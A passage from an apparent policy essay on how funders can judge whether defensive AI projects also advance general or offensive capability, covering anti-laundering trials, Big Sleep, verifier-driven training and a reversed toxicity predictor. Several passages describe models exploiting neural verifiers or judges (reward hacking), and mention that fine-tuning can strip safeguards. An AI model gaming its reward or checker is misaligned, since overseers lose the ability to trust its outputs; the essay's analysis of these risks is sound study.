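In computer security, specialist models seem to do best when the answer comes from a fixed list, as in sorting documents or naming a type of weakness. Their advantage shrinks or disappears on broader questions. The 120-billion-parameter general model, which had no special training in security, beat Cisco's specialist on multiple-choice questions. On long, multi-step tasks, nothing here suggests that a small specialist can match a frontier model. The developers of alias3-micro claim a lead only over open models of similar size, and its score is far below the best frontier result on the full Cybench puzzles, though Kassianik and colleagues scored those puzzles differently.

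None of these studies repeats the same defensive task with each new generation of models, so they can't show how quickly general models are overtaking narrow ones, if they are. Narrow models built from general models also improve when their base models do. A team that fine-tunes the latest open-weight model may regain a lead it lost a year earlier, if someone funds the work again. A genomic model trained from scratch doesn't benefit from better base models, but general language models aren't yet an obvious replacement for it.

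The better a general model is than a narrow one at a defensive task, the more protection is lost by insisting on the narrow one. Suppose criminals send a group of hospitals 100,000 fraudulent emails a month. A narrow filter catches 94% of them, and a general model already on sale catches 97%. If a funder insists on the narrow filter, 6,000 emails get through each month instead of 3,000. This prevents almost no gain in general capability, because the general model exists whether or not the hospitals use it. If reaching 97% required training a more capable general model, insisting on the narrow filter would prevent some gain in general capability. If the narrow filter catches as many emails as the general model, the funder can insist on it without letting more fraudulent emails through.

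## Trials of tools built on data only defenders hold

The hospitals in that example have records of the fraudulent emails their staff have reported, which no outside developer has. Suppose they train a filter on those reports and on records of who normally writes to whom. A criminal who copies the training code gets a method that is probably already public, but not the records that make the filter good. This is the reasoning behind the defender-data test. If a tool's advantage comes from records that attackers can't get, a funder can support the tool, and even let the team publish its code, without giving attackers much. But if a narrow model was trained on public data, as the plasmid classifiers were, anyone can repeat the training.

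### Removing the data

A funder can check whether the advantage comes from the private records. The team builds the tool twice with the same algorithm, once with those records and once with only the data an attacker could get, and measures how much worse the second version performs. Both versions should flag the same number of cases, because a tool can catch more criminals by accusing more people.

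Suppose the hospitals' filter catches 900 of 1,000 fraudulent emails with the records and 850 without them. Someone who copied the method without the records would have a filter that works nearly as well. If the filter catches only 300 without the records, the copy would be much less useful.

A team that trained its model on the records has to train the second version from scratch, because the first model's parameters retain what it learned from them. If the tool only looks up the records while running, the team can disconnect them instead.

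A large drop in performance without the records shows that the defense depends on them, but it doesn't show that the tool is harmless without them. A flaw-finding model might do twice as well on a company's software when given the company's private maintenance notes, but it would still find flaws in other people's software without them. The funder therefore also needs to test the tool without the records on an offensive task. Neither test measures general capability, so the funder would still need before-and-after scores on general benchmarks.

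### Payment records in Project Hertha

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has run two trials on money laundering that come close to this check. Launderers often move money through chains of accounts at different banks, so no bank sees the whole chain. The operator of a payment system sees payments between all the banks but knows much less about each customer.

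*Project Hertha*, a joint project of the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England published in June 2025, tested whether the operator's view would help the banks. The operator's model gave each account a risk score based only on the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the sender and receiver. The banks then added the score to their own models' inputs.

The data were synthetic. The project team trained generative models on anonymized bank records and used them to simulate a year of activity in 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks, with 308 million transactions. The team then inserted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. Seven types appeared in the training data, and the other three were held back to test detection of new schemes.

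The table shows the percentage of illicit accounts that each arrangement found. Each used XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many small decision trees, and flagged 1% of accounts.

| Type of scheme | Operator alone | Banks alone | Banks with the operator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 48 | 52 | 57 |
| New | 31 | 33 | 41 |
| All | 39 | 44 | 49 |

Without the operator's scores, the banks would therefore miss about a tenth of the illicit accounts they find with them, and about a fifth of those in new schemes. The BIS Innovation Hub itself calls the improvement material but small. The scores also reduced false alarms modestly. About 1% of accounts were illicit and the models flagged 1%, so roughly 56 of every 100 flags would have been wrong without the scores and 51 with them.

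These figures understate how much the tool depends on defender data, because both versions used the banks' own customer records. A criminal who copied the algorithm would have neither those records nor the operator's scores, and the trial did not test a version with both removed.

Another comparison in the trial suggests that records of confirmed past cases matter most. When the operator's model learned from these cases, it found 39% of illicit accounts. A model that had no past cases and only looked for unusual patterns found 6%, and more than nine in ten of its flags were false alarms. The two models used different algorithms, which may explain some of the difference, but the difference is so large that a funder should ask who holds the list of confirmed cases, as well as who holds the payment records. A launderer may know which of his own schemes failed but is unlikely to know much about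 other people's.

The trial's main weakness is that experts designed the laundering schemes. The model may have learned the experts' idea of laundering better than it would learn real laundering. The data also contained no company accounts.

### Pooled records in Project Aurora

BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) examined a similar question for cross-border payments. Its synthetic data covered two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses at 29 financial institutions in six countries. The project team inserted two kinds of money laundering: chains of transfers through many accounts, and deposits kept small enough to avoid reporting rules.

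The best-known result is that pooling data across borders could triple the number of launderers found, but a large part of that gain came from better software, which criminals can copy. Fixed rules applied separately at each institution found at most 25% of launderers. A machine-learning model using pooled, privacy-protected data from all six countries found about 75%. Even when each institution used only its own records, machine learning found more than twice as many launderers as the rules.

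The false alarms give a better idea of what the pooled data added. For every 1,000 false alarms from the fixed rules, a graph neural network, which learns from links between accounts, would produce about 600 with each institution's own records and about 250 with a whole country's. The model is the same in both cases, so the drop from 600 to 250 is due to the wider data.

Simpler models gained much less from the wider data. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, improved only slightly, perhaps because the team did not tune each model separately. A funder who ran the data-removal check with logistic regression could wrongly conclude that the pooled records hardly mattered, when the model just couldn't make good use of them. Running the check with several models, including the strongest available, would be safer.

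Swift, the cooperative whose network carries payment messages between banks, reports that a model several institutions trained jointly was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The trial used ten million artificial transactions.

All three trials suggest that shared records help, but none measures how much real records would add. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* page, last updated in July 2025, describes real-world trials as essential. It announces a second phase meant to include them but gives no results.

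### Threat intelligence and a flaw in SQLite

Google's Big Sleep case, which Bengio and colleagues mention, involves a real attack rather than synthetic data. Google says in *A summer of security* that its threat intelligence group, which tracks attackers, supplied information that led the Big Sleep agent to a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. According to Google, the flaw was "known only to threat actors", who were about to exploit it. SQLite's maintainers released a fix in late June 2025.

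The intelligence was a good example of data only defenders hold, since attackers rarely know what a defender has noticed about them. Discovering the flaw didn't help these attackers, because they already knew about it. The fix may have shown other attackers where to look, but only people who hadn't installed it were still exposed.

If Google's account is accurate, the case shows that a defender can use private intelligence to direct an AI agent to a flaw in time to prevent an attack. It doesn't show how much the intelligence contributed, because Google has not published a run of the same search without it. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to give technical details, leaving it unclear what information Big Sleep had received or how Google knew an attack was coming. The Hacker News (2025) adds that Google did not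 name the attackers.

SecurityWeek found no reports of attackers exploiting earlier SQLite flaws, and the US government's catalog of exploited flaws, which is incomplete, listed none. The lack of reports doesn't contradict Google's claim, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence to check it against. Google also chose which case to publicize, and outsiders can't tell how many tips led nowhere.

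Big Sleep had already found another SQLite flaw in 2024, which Google's researchers then failed to find by fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail). SecurityWeek's account of that discovery mentions no threat intelligence, so the agent can probably find flaws without a tip. It probably used the tip mainly to decide where to look. An attacker who obtained Big Sleep without Google's intelligence would still have a capable flaw-finding tool. The project's safety therefore depends on Google's control of the agent at least as much as on its private data.

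### Leaks from the records or the model

Private records protect a tool only while they stay private. Pooling them makes theft more rewarding, and the BIS Innovation Hub warns that a shared store of payment data could become a "honeypot" for organized crime, corrupt insiders and hostile states. It describes this as a risk and does not report a breach. It also warns that intruders might try to corrupt the data, which could be worse than theft if the changes made a laundering scheme look like ordinary business.

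The damage from a leak depends on what leaks. A list of accounts under investigation would help launderers immediately, but would lose most of its value once they abandoned those accounts. Labeled examples of past schemes would stay useful for longer, because a launderer could train his own detector on them and adjust his transfers until it raised no alarm. Those examples would also become outdated, because in Hertha's design banks keep reporting which flagged accounts turned out to be criminal, and the real detector would keep learning from those new reports after the leak.

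A trained model can also reveal information about its training data. In federated learning, each institution trains a shared model on its own records and sends out only the changes to the model's parameters. The BIS Innovation Hub notes that someone might be able to reconstruct the original records from those changes. It suggests combining the changes cryptographically, so that nobody sees any one institution's contribution, but it did not test this.

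A launderer who gets the finished detector may not need the records, since he can test his plans against it, much as a pathogen designer could use a stolen attribution tool. The Hertha team wants the operator to tell banks why it flagged an account, so that they can investigate properly. This creates a weaker version of the same problem, because an employee could pass the explanations to criminals, who would learn what to avoid.

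Synthetic data also complicate the test. The Hertha team expects its artificial records to help others develop and compare detectors. If the records are realistic enough for that, a criminal who obtains them can also train a fairly good detector without stealing anything from a bank. He still couldn't see other people's payments, but he could test his methods against the detector. A funder should therefore ask whether the team plans to release synthetic copies of its data, and repeat the data-removal check with those copies instead of the real records. If the tool does almost as well, releasing the copies would give away most of the defenders' advantage.

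### Records that reach a general developer

Banks and hospitals often need outside companies to build or run their models, and some of those companies also develop general AI. If such a company trains its next general model on the bank's or hospital's records, the advantage is no longer limited to defenders. A model that has learned from thousands of hospital reports to recognize fraudulent emails could protect many other organizations, but a criminal with an account could also ask it which of his draft emails looks most convincing.

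The effect on general capability would probably depend on the kind of record. Training a language model on tables of payment times and amounts seems unlikely to improve it much at anything else. Written investigations of computer intrusions might help considerably more, because they show an expert reasoning through a long problem to a confirmed answer. A developer could also use the confirmed answers as a reward signal. OpenAI's 2023 call for teams to collect and label defenders' data could have produced this kind of material.

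The Swift trial shows why a funder should ask what a technology partner may keep and reuse. Finextra names Google Cloud among the partners, and Google also develops frontier models. The trial posed little danger, because its transactions were artificial and federated learning would have kept real ones inside each bank. In a live service, the danger would depend on what the contract let the partner keep. The contract would have to cover the original records, model updates, logs and investigators' decisions, and bar the partner from using any of them to train other models.

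Neither BIS trial tested how much a general model gains from such records. The funder could estimate the gain by fine-tuning an open-weight model on a sample of the records, using computers the defenders control, and comparing its scores on general and offensive benchmarks before and after.

### Stronger models without the records

Private records may also lose their value because models improve. Hertha offers some evidence, since the team repeated its experiment with UniTTab, a deep-learning model built for tables of transactions. The scores below are average precision, which measures how well a model ranks illicit accounts above legitimate ones, with 1 being a perfect score.

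| Schemes and model | Banks alone | Banks with the operator's scores |
|---|---|---|
| All schemes, XGBoost | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| All schemes, UniTTab | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| New schemes, XGBoost | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| New schemes, UniTTab | 0.19 | 0.24 |

On new schemes, UniTTab without the operator's scores did better than XGBoost with them (0.19 versus 0.15). A bank using XGBoost would therefore have gained more on new schemes by switching to UniTTab than by getting the scores. But the scores also improved UniTTab's results on new schemes more than XGBoost's, so they were still useful with the better model.

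The figures are too rough to support much more than that. The BIS Innovation Hub elsewhere gives XGBoost's score for banks alone on all schemes as 0.44 rather than 0.48, a larger difference than some of those in the table. The trial also doesn't show that a general model could match a defensive tool without any private records, because UniTTab is a specialist model and had the banks' own records throughout.

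Whether a general model could eventually match the tool without the defenders' records probably depends on what the records contribute. Some mainly teach a skill, as examples of fraudulent emails teach a filter to recognize fraud. A general model may learn the same skill from public text or a few examples. Other records supply facts that a model can't work out through general ability, such as which account sent money to which other account this morning. Google's intelligence about the SQLite attackers was similar. A funder can be more confident in an advantage that rests on such facts. If the advantage rests on a skill, the team should repeat the data-removal check whenever a much better general model appears.

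### Privacy and control over the records

The data that make these tools hard to copy describe the lives of people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The earlier formula for net benefit leaves out the harm of exposing these data, so a funder has to count that harm separately.

Aurora gives some idea of how much protecting such data would reduce detection. The team first tried homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer analyze data without decrypting them, but the encrypted records were too large to handle. It then encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the rest. With these protections, the best cross-border arrangement found about 75% of launderers, compared with about 80% without them. That loss seems acceptable, although the BIS Innovation Hub warns that someone with other information might still be able to identify people in the protected data.

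The results are worse when the records stay at separate institutions. Institutions that trained a shared model through federated learning, without pooling records, found slightly under 70% of launderers. This arrangement produced 40% fewer false alarms than fixed rules, while central pooling produced 80% fewer. If the rules produced 1,000 false alarms, federated learning would leave 600 and central pooling 200. The people wrongly flagged in the additional 400 might reasonably prefer the central pool, since banks investigate customers they suspect and sometimes close their accounts. Neither arrangement is therefore clearly better for privacy.

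The stronger objection to a central pool is the power it gives its operator, who can see who pays whom across one or more countries and could track journalists or political opponents as easily as money launderers. For similar reasons, Buterin objects to defenses that strengthen central authorities. The Hertha design reduces the danger by using coded identifiers and sending banks scores instead of other banks' records. But many real payment systems also hold names and addresses, so an operator could later remove that protection.

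The test also favors organizations that are already powerful. Few other defenders have both the advanced agent and the in-house intelligence on attackers that Google used to search for the SQLite flaw. A funder who insisted on defender data would often be paying large banks, technology companies and governments to build on records they already control. The funder could limit this by making the grant conditional on sharing the results with smaller organizations. A small bank, for example, could use the operator's risk scores without holding the payment records behind them.

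## Experiments in which checkers train stronger generators

The money-laundering detectors check payments but don't make them, and a funder might count that in the detectors' favor whatever data they use. A verifier can't write an intrusion tool or design a molecule, and its worst mistakes are approving something faulty or rejecting something sound. Verification also becomes more useful to defenders as AI systems produce more code than anyone has time to read.

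The objection is that developers can train a generator to raise any score a computer can calculate, including a verifier's verdict. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. As the blogger NOTA6 (2026) summarizes in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, Wei concludes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and that AI will eventually master every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. "Law" is a strong word for this, but if Wei is roughly right, a grant for a better checker also pays for part of a better generator.

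### The loop with numbers

In each training round, the generator produces several answers to a task, the verifier scores them, and the algorithm trains the generator to produce answers more like those that scored above average.

In one widely used version, group relative policy optimization, the size of the push depends on a candidate's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

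Suppose the hypothetical flaw-finding model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets four right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The advantage is then 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

A hypothetical generator with a single parameter illustrates the effect over several rounds. The parameter is the log-odds of a right answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is the generator's success rate. With a step size of one, the algorithm raises the parameter by about √(p(1 − p)) in each round. Starting from 25%, the success rate rises to 34%, 45%, 58%, 69% and 78% over five rounds. A real model has billions of parameters and learns much more slowly, but it improves in the same way, without anyone showing it a correct answer.

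If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the generator learns nothing. A verifier can therefore strengthen only skills the generator already shows occasionally. If the verifier passes a wrong answer, the algorithm reinforces it as strongly as a right one.

### Choosing answers and training on them

An early experiment used a verifier without training the generator on the verifier's scores. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected 8,500 school math problems and fine-tuned models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to solve them. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict whether a solution was right. For each new problem, the generator produced 100 solutions and the verifier picked one.

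Using the verifier to choose among candidate solutions improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger would have. The verifier didn't help when the training set was small. A smaller version of the system did best with about 400 candidates per problem, and its results got worse with more. Cobbe and colleagues think the larger search turned up more wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

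A checker can improve a generator's results even if nobody trains the generator on the checker's scores, because a user can generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. But a checker that works well in occasional use may fail when someone searches hard for answers it will pass.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the scores for training. They started from a base model by the Chinese company DeepSeek and gave it no human examples of reasoning. At each training step, the model answered each of 32 questions 16 times. Simple programs compared its mathematical answers with known ones and ran its code against prepared test cases. The model also earned an equally weighted reward for putting its answers in the right format.

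After 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence because it compares the same model before and after training. But Guo and colleagues attribute the gain only partly to "a reliable verifier". They also credit hard questions, enough computing power and a base model that already had the potential.

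The gains were largest on tasks that a program could check. Reasoning training did much less for scores on benchmarks that measure which answers people prefer, and those scores rose mainly after the team added other kinds of data. Performance on software engineering tasks also improved little, because checking each attempt took too long for training at scale. The team avoided using a neural network as the verifier for reasoning tasks, because generators learn to exploit such networks during long training. The team used the finished model to train several smaller ones and published all the models, so other developers could build on the gains without repeating the training.

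### AlphaProof and the Lean proof checker

A model can reach the right final answer through bad reasoning, so comparing final answers is a weak check on a proof. A much stronger check is to write the statement and proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and have the software check every step. Programmers can use the same kind of tool to formally verify software.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned by attempting proofs in Lean. It needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a fine-tuned Gemini model translated about a million math problems from ordinary language into Lean statements, and the general training set reached 80 million problems. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated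 millions of variants and trained on them before trying the original again.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the contest. Together with a geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, one point below a gold medal (Google DeepMind, 2024). The computation took days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. The score doesn't measure how much Lean contributed compared with the language model, the search method or the computing power.

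AlphaProof is a difficult case for the verifier test. Lean's proof checker is public and only accepts or rejects proofs, so a funder who asked whether it generates anything would have approved it. But Google DeepMind used the checker's results to train AlphaProof, at a scale of millions of checks that no human grader could have matched.

### A trained judge that rewards the prover

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a language model, called the verifier, to grade such proofs. Experts scored sample proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. If the expert's score was *s* and the verifier predicted *s′*, the verifier received a reward of 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

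The verifier could earn this reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score while reporting errors that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to judge the verifier's criticisms. Adding its judgment to the reward raised the average quality of the criticisms, as scored by that model, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's proof scores less accurate.

The team then used the verifier to reward a proof generator. As the generator improved, it produced proofs whose errors were harder to spot, and the team trained the verifier on these proofs. In the last two rounds, software replaced the human graders. It labeled each new proof by running the verifier many times and checking its objections. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with expert opinion.

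The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs, so these results don't rely on the verifier's own scores. The results required a compute-heavy search that started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and allowed up to 16 rounds of revision.

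The design also undermines the test's distinction between verifiers and generators. In each round, the team started the generator from the verifier's parameters, and the final model did both jobs. A foundation might think it had avoided funding a generator by funding an open-weight proof verifier, but it would still have funded a good starting point for a generator.

### NVIDIA's system at the 2026 olympiad

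The chip company NVIDIA has since reused the design. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely followed DeepSeek's reward scheme to train one version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. They chose 9,597 problems that the model solved in one to three of four attempts, which avoids groups in which every answer gets the same score. They trained another version on examples of proofs and proof checks written by a DeepSeek model. Together with the original model, these two versions scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

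Moshkov and colleagues also tested the versions separately on 30 problems worth 210 points. The original scored 162, the version trained on examples 165, and the version trained by reinforcement learning 180. The 18-point gain over the original is real but modest, and it may be somewhat inflated because NVIDIA selected the problems partly by how the original had done on them, including ten it had failed to solve. Each version also checked and revised its own proofs, so the scores reflect those skills as well as skill at writing proofs.

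Their audit tested the checkers on 300 difficult proofs. The original model passed 32% of the wrong ones even when all eight of its judgments had to agree. The competition system, which required 16 unanimous judgments from the two trained versions, passed only 1% of the wrong proofs but rejected 81% of the correct ones. Rejecting that many correct proofs is tolerable in a search, where a rejected proof stays available for revision, but a defender whose checker rejected four out of five good repairs would soon stop using it.

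Even so, the system overrated its answers to two of the six olympiad problems, and so did a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A generator trained against such judges could learn to write incorrect proofs that all of them accept.

### General models with the same checkers

General models now outperform older specialized ones on many tasks. By April 2026, two systems had each proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam in Lean, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, then got the same result from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 using a simple program that lets a model write a Lean proof, read the error messages and try again.

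The *h1* experiments involve no further training. On 100 research-level statements with known solutions, the inexpensive open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash proved 50 with a spending limit of less than about $0.30 per problem. AlphaProof also proved 50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved 78. On 100 advanced algebra problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43, while Leanstral 1.5, a model trained specifically for Lean, solved 34. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes a larger agent that now uses AlphaProof as one of its tools, calling it for individual steps of a proof.

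These results show that a checker can help a model a great deal while the model works on a problem. They don't show that training on checked answers has stopped mattering, and the developers of the general models have probably used plenty of it, as DeepSeek did for R1. How the model is connected to the checker also matters. On 100 Putnam problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in an older program but better in *h1*, which uses Lean more efficiently. So a grant that only made a checker faster or its error messages clearer could improve the results of every model connected to it.

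In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI claims that an unreleased internal system settled a question about fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the system found its solution after 88 hours and that translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17. Lean checked the proof only after it was finished, so the result provides little evidence about training on Lean. Mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it so far, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI later released 722 manuscripts covering hundreds of open questions, many with Lean versions.

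The pace of this progress gives funders reason to lower their estimate of how much one more mathematics checker would advance general capability. The leading developers already have Lean, trained judges and plenty of problems. A checker could have a larger effect in a field where nobody yet has an automatic way to tell good work from bad.

### A safety score in reverse

In mathematics, the concern is mostly general capability. A case from drug research involves offensive capability, and it did not require a better generator.

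*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes an experiment with drug-design software that normally used a toxicity predictor to steer its designs away from harmful molecules. When the researchers reversed the toxicity score, it steered the designs toward harmful molecules instead. Within six hours, the software had produced tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be potent chemical weapons, according to Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI in drug discovery.

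These were computer predictions, and turning one into a weapon would take much more work. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), von Csefalvay objects that the world already has more than enough chemical warfare agents without AI's help. That is a fair point about how much the software added, at least for an attacker satisfied with a known agent. But the verifier test still fails, because the toxicity predictor, which was built for safety and generated nothing itself, steered the software toward harmful molecules.

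Reversing a checker's scores to train a generator is dangerous when the outputs the checker rejects are useful to an attacker. Reversing a toxicity score is dangerous because an attacker wants the molecules it rejects. If someone reversed the verdicts of Lean, the proof checker, a generator would learn to write invalid proofs, which are easy to produce and useless. A funder can therefore ask what the outputs with the worst scores could be used for.

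Attackers can use some checkers without reversing their scores. A program that confirms software flaws, for example, gives its highest score to a working exploit. As noted earlier, attribution tools and fraud detectors can help an attacker refine a disguise.

### Which checkers carry the risk

According to NOTA6, Wei considers a task easy to verify when the answer is objectively right or wrong, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict correlates closely with real quality, and the score is graded so that it can rank answers. Slow checks held back DeepSeek's training on software engineering, which supports the condition about speed. But right-or-wrong rewards were enough for its R1 model, so a graded score isn't essential.

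The table applies those ideas and covers who can get the checker and who already has one. The entries are rough judgments, and the flaw confirmer and the air-filter trial are hypothetical.

| Checker | Speed and cost | Works without people | Breadth of tasks | Public | AI developers have an equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Usually fast and cheap | Yes | All of mathematics, some software | Yes | Yes |
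| Test cases for code | Fast for short programs, slow for large ones | Yes | Most programming | Often | Yes |
| Trained proof grader | Moderate | Yes, after experts score the first examples | Written mathematics | Some | Yes |
| Toxicity predictor | Fast and cheap | Yes | Molecules | Some | Probably |
| Software flaw confirmer | Moderate | Yes | Computer intrusion | Up to the funder | Probably |
| Classroom air-filter trial | One winter, expensive | No | Indoor air | Yes | No |

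The classroom trial is also a verifier, since it tests whether a filter design protects people. But it produces only one result a year, which is too few to train a generator on.

Defenders want checkers to be fast, cheap and automated for the same reasons developers do, so a funder can't easily give up those properties. A bank, for example, can't wait a week for a checker to assess a payment. Even with a large judge, checking takes too little compute to be much of an obstacle to training. NVIDIA used 16 of its 272 computing nodes for judging and the rest for generating proofs and updating the model.

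Accuracy involves the same conflict. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested small models for judging mathematical answers that simple rules had not already accepted. Of the trained models listed, the best was right about 90% of the time when it accepted an answer, and it accepted about 86% of the correct answers. Such errors might make a checker a worse reward signal, but a funder who left them in on purpose would also weaken the defense. A developer might repair the checker anyway, as DeepSeek did by retraining its verifier.

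A funder has more choice over the other properties. A checker for one hospital's email system trains a much narrower skill than one that covers all programming. The team can keep the checker on its own computers. Or the funder can support a checker that is worse than what AI developers already have, which helps defenders without helping the developers. To judge the effect on offensive capability, the funder would also have to ask whether attackers have an equivalent, because a tool that is ordinary at an AI company may be new to a criminal group.

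In computer security, it is easier to verify that a program has a flaw than to verify that it has none. One input that breaks into the program proves that a flaw exists, and a computer can often confirm it quickly. To show that there is no such flaw, a checker has to account for every input an attacker might choose. Finding flaws therefore gives a cleaner reward signal than writing secure software. Repairing a flaw falls between the two, because a computer can confirm that the repair stops the known attack and keeps the program working, but can't easily confirm that it leaves no other way in.

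### Tests that become training material

People who evaluate AI systems also build checkers, such as automatically scored hacking tasks, which someone else could reuse to train a model to hack better.

The experiments above show how easily tests turn into training material, although none of them used a safety evaluation. DeepSeek took 17,503 problems from a website that collects contests for people. R1's code had to pass test cases for programming competitions. NVIDIA used 133 problems from an existing benchmark and recent contests to decide which stage of its example-trained model to keep. This reuse is milder because the model didn't learn from those problems directly, but they still helped produce a better model.

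Keeping the final test questions secret stops a model from memorizing the answers, but a developer with the scoring program can still write new questions and train the model on them. AlphaProof, for example, trained on millions of problem variants that it had generated itself.

Evaluators could make it harder to train a generator with their checker by keeping the scoring program on their own server and limiting how many attempts each user may submit. R1's training used about 5.3 million scored answers, while a team evaluating a model or checking its own software usually needs far fewer. The limit would be less effective against someone who only wanted the best of 100 candidates, as in the experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, or someone who trained an imitation of the checker on the verdicts it returned.

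### Training safer generators

Supporters of verification can reply that the same loop makes generators safer. If a checker can reward correct proofs, it can also reward secure code, honest answers or refusals to help with an attack. For example, DeepSeek labeled responses to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe, trained a model to tell the two apart, and used that model's scores as part of the reward near the end of R1's training.

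R1's safety training offset only part of the danger added by its stronger reasoning. Guo and colleagues rate the model's safety as moderate on its own, similar to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when a separate filter screens its answers. They also warn that its stronger reasoning could make a dangerous plan more workable if someone got around its safeguards, and that further fine-tuning could remove those safeguards from the public model.

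In DeepSeekMath-V2, about a quarter of the generator's reward depended on how accurately it assessed its own proof, so when a proof had an error, the generator earned more by admitting it than by claiming success. Honesty and ability improved together, because a model that recognizes its mistakes can also correct them. But when NVIDIA adopted the scheme, it kept the reward for correct proofs and dropped the one for accurate self-assessment, so a funder who pays for a safety reward can't assume that the next developer will use it.

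The team on the hypothetical C-to-Rust project could likewise add a checker that gives no reward to any translation with a known kind of security hole. The model would probably learn to write safer code, but the same training would still make it a better programmer.

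## Defenses that still work without AI

The C-to-Rust model may learn about programming in general, but the translations it writes are ordinary programs. A hospital that installs one can run it for years without any AI, and would be just as safe if the owner shut the model down. A fraud detector, by contrast, protects a bank only while the detector is running.

The removal test asks a funder to imagine taking the AI out of a finished defense and to estimate how much protection would remain:

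R = protection without the AI / protection with the AI

R is 1 for classroom air filters and much lower for software that looks for money laundering. In Project Aurora, going back from machine learning to fixed rules at each institution would leave R below one half. When R is low, the defense depends heavily on the AI, so improving the defense usually means improving the model.

Whether a defense works without AI depends on when the funder imagines removing the AI. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes lean-zip, a file-compression library that Kim Morrison, a developer of Lean, wrote with Anthropic's Claude Code in about 660 sessions over two months. Anyone can now use the library without Claude, but writing it by hand would probably have taken Morrison much longer. The test concerns the finished defense, so R is 1 here, but a funder should also ask who will maintain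 it. If the maintainers don't have the time or money to update the library without a model, R will fall as the software around it changes.

A project with a high R can still be harmful. For example, an AI model could design a self-spreading animal vaccine, and the vaccine virus would then spread without further use of AI. A high R also doesn't show that a defense works, since an ineffective lamp performs equally badly with or without AI.

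### Ultraviolet light and air filters

Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a wavelength of about 222 nanometers. Lamps shine it into occupied rooms to disable viruses before people inhale them. It strongly affects viruses in the laboratory, but *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, a trial protocol from January 2024, calls its clinical benefit unproven.

A simple model shows why removing most of the virus from a room's air may prevent only a small share of infections. Suppose an infected person releases virus at a steady rate into a room whose ventilation replaces the air twice an hour. If the air mixes well, the concentration of virus is inversely proportional to the number of air changes per hour. A filter or lamp equivalent to four more air changes an hour raises that number from two to six, which cuts the concentration by two thirds. But if people catch only 30%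 of their infections in that room, and their risk there falls in proportion to the concentration, total infections fall by 20%.

Field results so far are modest. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* reports a randomized trial of ultraviolet appliances in the common spaces of homes for older adults. The researchers recorded 596 infections over 211,952 bed-days. They found no significant difference in the infection rate per zone in each cycle of the study, but when they modeled infections across all the cycles, the appliances reduced them by 0.319 a week, or 12.2%. A reduction of that size is plausible for lamps that cover only shared rooms, but a funder shouldn't count on it because the two analyses gave different results. Results for older germicidal lamps, which use longer wavelengths, also may not carry over to far-UVC.

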